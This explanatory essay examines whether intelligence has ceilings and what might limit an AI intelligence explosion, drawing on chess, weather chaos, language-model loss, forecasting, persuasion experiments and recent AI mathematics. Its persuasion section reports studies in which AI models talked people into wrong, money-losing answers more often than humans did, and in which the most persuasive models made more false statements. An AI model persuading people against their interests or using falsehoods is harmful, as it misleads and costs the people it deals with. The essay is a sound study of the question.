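The physicist David Deutsch rejected the idea of a fundamentally higher kind of mind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. Deutsch argued that people are universal in a similar way. By proposing explanations and criticising them, they can explain anything that has an explanation. In his view, an AI system could do the same, but it couldn't understand anything that people couldn't.

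Nobody can test this claim directly, because people couldn't offer an idea beyond all human minds as a counterexample. The comparison with computers also doesn't fully support Deutsch's claim, because someone can follow a program without understanding it. A young child can learn to apply the rules of logic to symbols without knowing what the symbols mean.

But even if Deutsch is right, people and machines could still differ enormously in practice. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* estimates that running an AI program by hand, with pencil and paper, would probably be a quadrillion times slower than running it on a computer. At that rate, one second of the AI's thinking would take about 32 million years by hand.

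Memory and insight matter too. A beginner who knows the rules of chess could in principle examine every possible line of play, but a grandmaster can often find a good move in seconds. A review of Deutsch's argument on the website Fourmilab suggests that people might explain everything by building tools, which could eventually include descendants far more intelligent than ourselves. If people may rely on such descendants, universality is no argument against superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch's claim is about indirect reach, while a quality superintelligence would surpass people in direct reach.

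Christiano's argument implied that software on fixed hardware must eventually stop improving, and the pencil-and-paper example gives a rough idea of how much it could improve. A person clearly couldn't run a human-level mind by hand in real time, however good the algorithm. On the Foresight Institute's estimate, the computation needed to run such a mind could therefore fall by less than a factor of a quadrillion, which still leaves room for a billionfold improvement.

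### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought a mind can't become much more intelligent unless its body, senses and surroundings develop with it, as speeding up a conveyor belt won't by itself raise a factory's output. He pointed out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and that people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. In his view, most human intelligence lies in civilisation, including its books, tools and institutions.

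Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. But most of the problems in that average have no pattern to learn. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would give no clue to the next toss, whereas in the real world they would be strong evidence of a biased coin.

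MIRI's reply illustrates the point with Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 1,001/1,002 after a thousand heads and no tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always assumes 73% heads. A person is even more general, because people also notice patterns such as alternating heads and tails. Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see Chollet use it as evidence about the limits of AI.

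The argument from IQ is also weak, because people all have much the same kind of brain, and the differences between them don't show what other designs could do. By the same reasoning, someone could have studied the cleverest chimpanzees and concluded that no primate would ever build a rocket.

MIRI's best counterexample to Chollet's claim about civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human. It used no human games, although people had built up knowledge of Go for centuries. But AlphaGo Zero could play as many practice games as it needed, with exact rules and a clear winner, whereas a system studying a new disease would have to wait for evidence from outside the computer.

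Genewein and colleagues describe a more recent version of this concern, the "abstraction barrier". They doubt that a language model trained only on writing from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. AI systems may be good at combining human concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. If so, they would have to learn by interacting with the world, and the speed of physical experiments would limit their progress. In 2026, AI found proofs for mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, but those problems were already stated in human concepts.

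Chollet went further and claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Bostrom wrote nearly the opposite in a 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, arguing that brain power was arguably the main limit on the development of civilisation. Anthropic's recent acceleration supports Bostrom, at least for AI research, because METR and Tadepalli both attribute a substantial part of it to AI assistance.

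*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) helps explain what Chollet got right. It distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology and other tools. People can do far more than their ancestors could, even though their brains are much the same. An AI system would also need tools, but a data centre already contains most of those needed for software research. The system can test a new training method on the same kind of chips it runs on. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker for AI software than for medicine or chip manufacturing.

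### Would improvement stop near human level?

Chalmers considered three ways the structure of intelligence might prevent an explosion. The first is that humans are already near the maximum, which he thought unlikely. The second is that more intelligent systems are possible but people can't create them. The third is that people can create them, but each generation improves less than the last.

His answer to the second worry depends on how people build AI. An exact copy of a human brain might be hard to improve, because copying it more accurately wouldn't make it more intelligent. But if people create AI through machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers have used machine learning so far, and it has already taken AI beyond human level at some tasks, such as choosing experiments efficiently in TasteVal.

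Chalmers also considered whether AI might reach a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. He thought the number of possible changes made this less likely. If only 1% of changes help and researchers try 1,000 unrelated ones, the chance that none helps is about 1 in 23,000. In practice, many changes fail for the same reason, so the chance of getting stuck is higher. But researchers can abandon a design and start again from a very different one, which Chalmers called "hill-leaping".

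Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as the most serious of the three obstacles. His main reply was that small differences in ability can have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This example is less convincing than it looks, because Turing also had an excellent education and built on other people's mathematics, as Chollet's argument would predict. He added that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

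Genewein and colleagues point out that large numbers could have a similar effect. Even if individual AI systems plateaued near human level, a group of millions might outperform any human organisation at work it could divide and check. The group would help less with a problem that needed one idea none of its members could produce.

Arle's 2025 thesis of "asymptotic intelligence" is a recent argument that intelligence has a ceiling. An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches but never reaches, and this ceiling could lie far above human ability. Evidence for a nearby ceiling would have to show different kinds of AI levelling off at about the same point, even with more computing power and better training. AI research skill doesn't yet show that pattern, since the best models are still becoming more efficient at the TasteVal tasks.

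## How close are people and machines to the best possible performance on particular tasks?

Some tasks have a performance ceiling close to human level, even if intelligence in general does not. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of task that leave little room to outperform people. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses. Others are so hard that nothing can do them well. For example, a superintelligence could not predict the winning numbers of a fair lottery any better than a person could.

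The research group AI Impacts (2022) counts choosing lunch from a menu among the easy tasks, because a better choice would hardly improve the lunch. A machine could still do such tasks faster or more cheaply than a person.

Test scores often can't show how much room for improvement is left. AI systems now get perfect marks in some of the hardest human mathematics and programming contests. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that such a test can't distinguish an excellent human from something far better. To find the real ceiling, researchers need a proof or an estimate of the best possible performance.

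### Perfect play in checkers and chess

The best possible result in checkers is known. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof required examining only some of them. Schaeffer and his colleagues worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until enough lines of play reached those solved positions. Their program can't lose, so no future player, however intelligent, can do better than draw with it. People had come close to this level without computers: Marion Tinsley, the human champion, lost only a handful of games in about forty years.

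Chess is far too large to solve in the same way. Computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and in one of these the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

For the full game, researchers can only estimate how highly a perfect player would be rated. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to win this share of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

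In 2011 Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used a chess engine to measure the size of players' mistakes at each rating. Extending the trend to zero mistakes gives a rating of about 3,600 for perfect play. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2,882 is about 720 below that, so at his best he could expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games against a perfect player.

That estimate may be too low. Engines miss some of the subtlest mistakes, which makes strong players look closer to perfect than they are. Engines have also passed 3,600 on computer rating lists, although those ratings come from games between engines and aren't strictly comparable with human ones.

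Chess engines still get stronger with more computing, but each doubling adds less. In tests by chess programmers in the 2010s, doubling the thinking time added over 100 rating points when searches were short and about 50 when they were long. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57% of the available points in a match. The best engines now draw with each other so often from ordinary openings that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. They may be close to perfect, but a player can make several small mistakes and still draw, so draws would become common well before anyone played perfectly.

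Computers kept improving after they reached human level. According to *Relative ability*, a home computer was about as good as a strong amateur in 1991, programs always beat people by 2006, and by around 2016 human advice no longer improved the programs' play.

### Why can't a better mind predict next month's weather?

Thinking longer helps a chess player find better moves because the whole position is visible, but it can't supply the detail missing from a weather forecaster's approximate measurements.

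This matters most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a weather service knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast lasts

2 days × log₂(3.2 / 0.1) = 10 days.

To forecast 14 days further, the service has to allow for seven more doublings, so its measurements must be 2^7, or 128, times as precise. For another 14 days, they would have to be 128 times as precise again, which would require thermometers accurate to six millionths of a degree.

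Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, real weather simulations do worse than a guess based on historical climate records. Better instruments would help, but some error would always remain, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure the position and motion of atoms.

In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, which makes long forecasts even harder. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that starting from measurements ten times as precise would extend forecasts by up to five days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

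The exact limit on weather forecasting is less certain than the mathematics of chaos, and it may be longer than two weeks. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model, GraphCast, until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. Its forecasts then kept some skill for more than 30 days. Real forecasters couldn't make those adjustments, which relied on later weather, and tiny errors may grow faster in the real atmosphere than in the model.

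Many features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, though it couldn't recover the detail that chaos destroys.

### Predicting lives and predicting text

People's lives may be even harder to predict than the weather. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child and recorded almost 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

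The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

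When many different methods reach the same low score, a ceiling is a reasonable explanation, but this ceiling applies only to those particular data. The teams knew nothing about what happened to the children after age nine, and 4,000 families is a small sample when each has 13,000 variables. The teams also worked before today's AI models existed. More information about each child might raise the ceiling considerably.

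Language models have a comparable limit. During training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and its loss measures how far the predictions are from what the writer wrote. Since people can continue most sentences in several ways, no model can bring the loss down to zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues estimated the lowest possible loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by fitting this formula to hundreds of training runs:

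loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, which leaves an irreducible error of 1.69. That is the uncertainty of choosing between about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, the paper's own model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81.

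No model has reached this limit, so its value is estimated by extending a curve. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got 1.82, which leaves much less room for improvement. The limit also applies only to predicting ordinary text. A model could reach it and still be far from the best possible mathematician, and developers now train models for mathematics by rewarding correct answers.

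### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the ceiling on many important tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that machines far outperform people at chess mainly because people think too slowly, and that speed matters much less in most other work. On many tasks, they expect a high rate of error that no amount of skill can remove, because the events are partly random. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

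A standard measure of forecasting is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% can expect 0.22. Large differences in skill can therefore produce small differences in score. However, nobody knows the true probability of an election result. A forecaster with better information could also reduce the first term.

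AI has quickly caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

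The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objects in *Not So Fast* to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

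Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than the best people, so a tie doesn't refute them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls forecasting a good test of their wider claim. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, human performance may be close to the limit in other fields too, but if AI keeps improving, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument looks much weaker. The bots' gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't yet favour either possibility.

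Some evidence from forecasting suggests a ceiling on performance. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Market prices might be close to the best possible forecast, or there may have been too few questions to detect a small improvement on them. One company founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If so, some prices were well short of the best possible forecast. But he also said that his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

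The benchmarks also cover a narrow kind of forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### How persuasive can anyone be?

Large experiments have produced mixed evidence about the limits of persuasion. In one, about 26,000 Americans read short political messages written by people or by language models of different sizes. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

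Conversations may be able to persuade people more than even the best single message could. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Conversations changed people's opinions substantially more than written messages did. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of opinion change on a 100-point agreement scale. Training a model specifically to persuade often increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, but the most persuasive models also made more false statements.

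Changing an opinion in a survey has no consequences for the participant, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would be no better than humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing this. Participants took a quiz in which correct answers earned money, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The AI succeeded about eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders, who also earned money for success. The gap was about ten points when the persuader was arguing for a wrong answer.

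Participants who believed a wrong answer lost money, so AI outperformed people at getting others to act against their interests. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad, and the sums were small. Persuading someone to knowingly make a serious sacrifice may be much harder, and these experiments don't show how much better AI could become at it. Heninger and Johnson suggest one possible limit. If chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, even a superintelligence might not be able to control a person precisely over a long period.

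### How much had mathematicians left undiscovered?

Mathematics depends much less on luck or missing measurements, so new proofs are good evidence of how much room people had left to improve. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, writes that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years.

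On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

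People still can't follow the argument. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* wrote that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. The proof still relied heavily on people. It draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge guided the work for months, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

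The answer to the invariant subspace problem is short by comparison. The problem concerns operators, rules that transform one point into another, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear operator maps some smaller part of the space into itself, apart from trivial cases. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in December 2026 that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample, described in a five-page paper.

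The Riemann proof may have been out of reach because it was too long for any person to write or check. A five-page counterexample is short enough for a specialist to write, but nobody had found it. People therefore had room to improve at finding ideas as well as in how much work they could do.

Forecasters had underestimated how much room for improvement remained in mathematics. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. By the end of November, AI had helped solve two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. No program can settle every mathematical question, but people were evidently far from that limit.

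### Which ceilings would slow AI research?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what would hold back progress once intelligence was plentiful. He listed five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells take time to grow and machines take time to run.
- Some questions need more data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
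- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and requirements such as clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, can't be broken.

Amodei expected intelligence to get around some of these limits over time, for example by designing faster experiments. Even with all five limits, he thought AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. Slow experiments and legal constraints delay progress, as Amdahl's law describes, while chaos and physical laws can limit it permanently.

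AI research doesn't depend on most of the abilities with known or suspected ceilings. Checkers has a proven ceiling, chess has one at an unknown level, and chaos limits detailed weather forecasts. The ceilings on predicting people's lives, forecasting politics and persuading people are only suspected. An AI system could design a better training method without being unusually good at any of these things.

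The limit on predicting text is more relevant. If the estimates of 1.69 to 1.82 are about right, larger training runs on ordinary text will reduce the loss by less and less, and researchers will have to get more of their gains from other kinds of training, as they already do in mathematics.

Chance also limits how well AI researchers can predict their own experiments. Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores because they start from different random numbers, and better judgement can't predict the difference. The best models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests were only about halfway to this limit, so they could still get better at choosing experiments. Even at the limit, researchers would have to run some experiments to learn the results. The time and chips those experiments need are likely to slow AI research sooner than any of the ceilings on ability.
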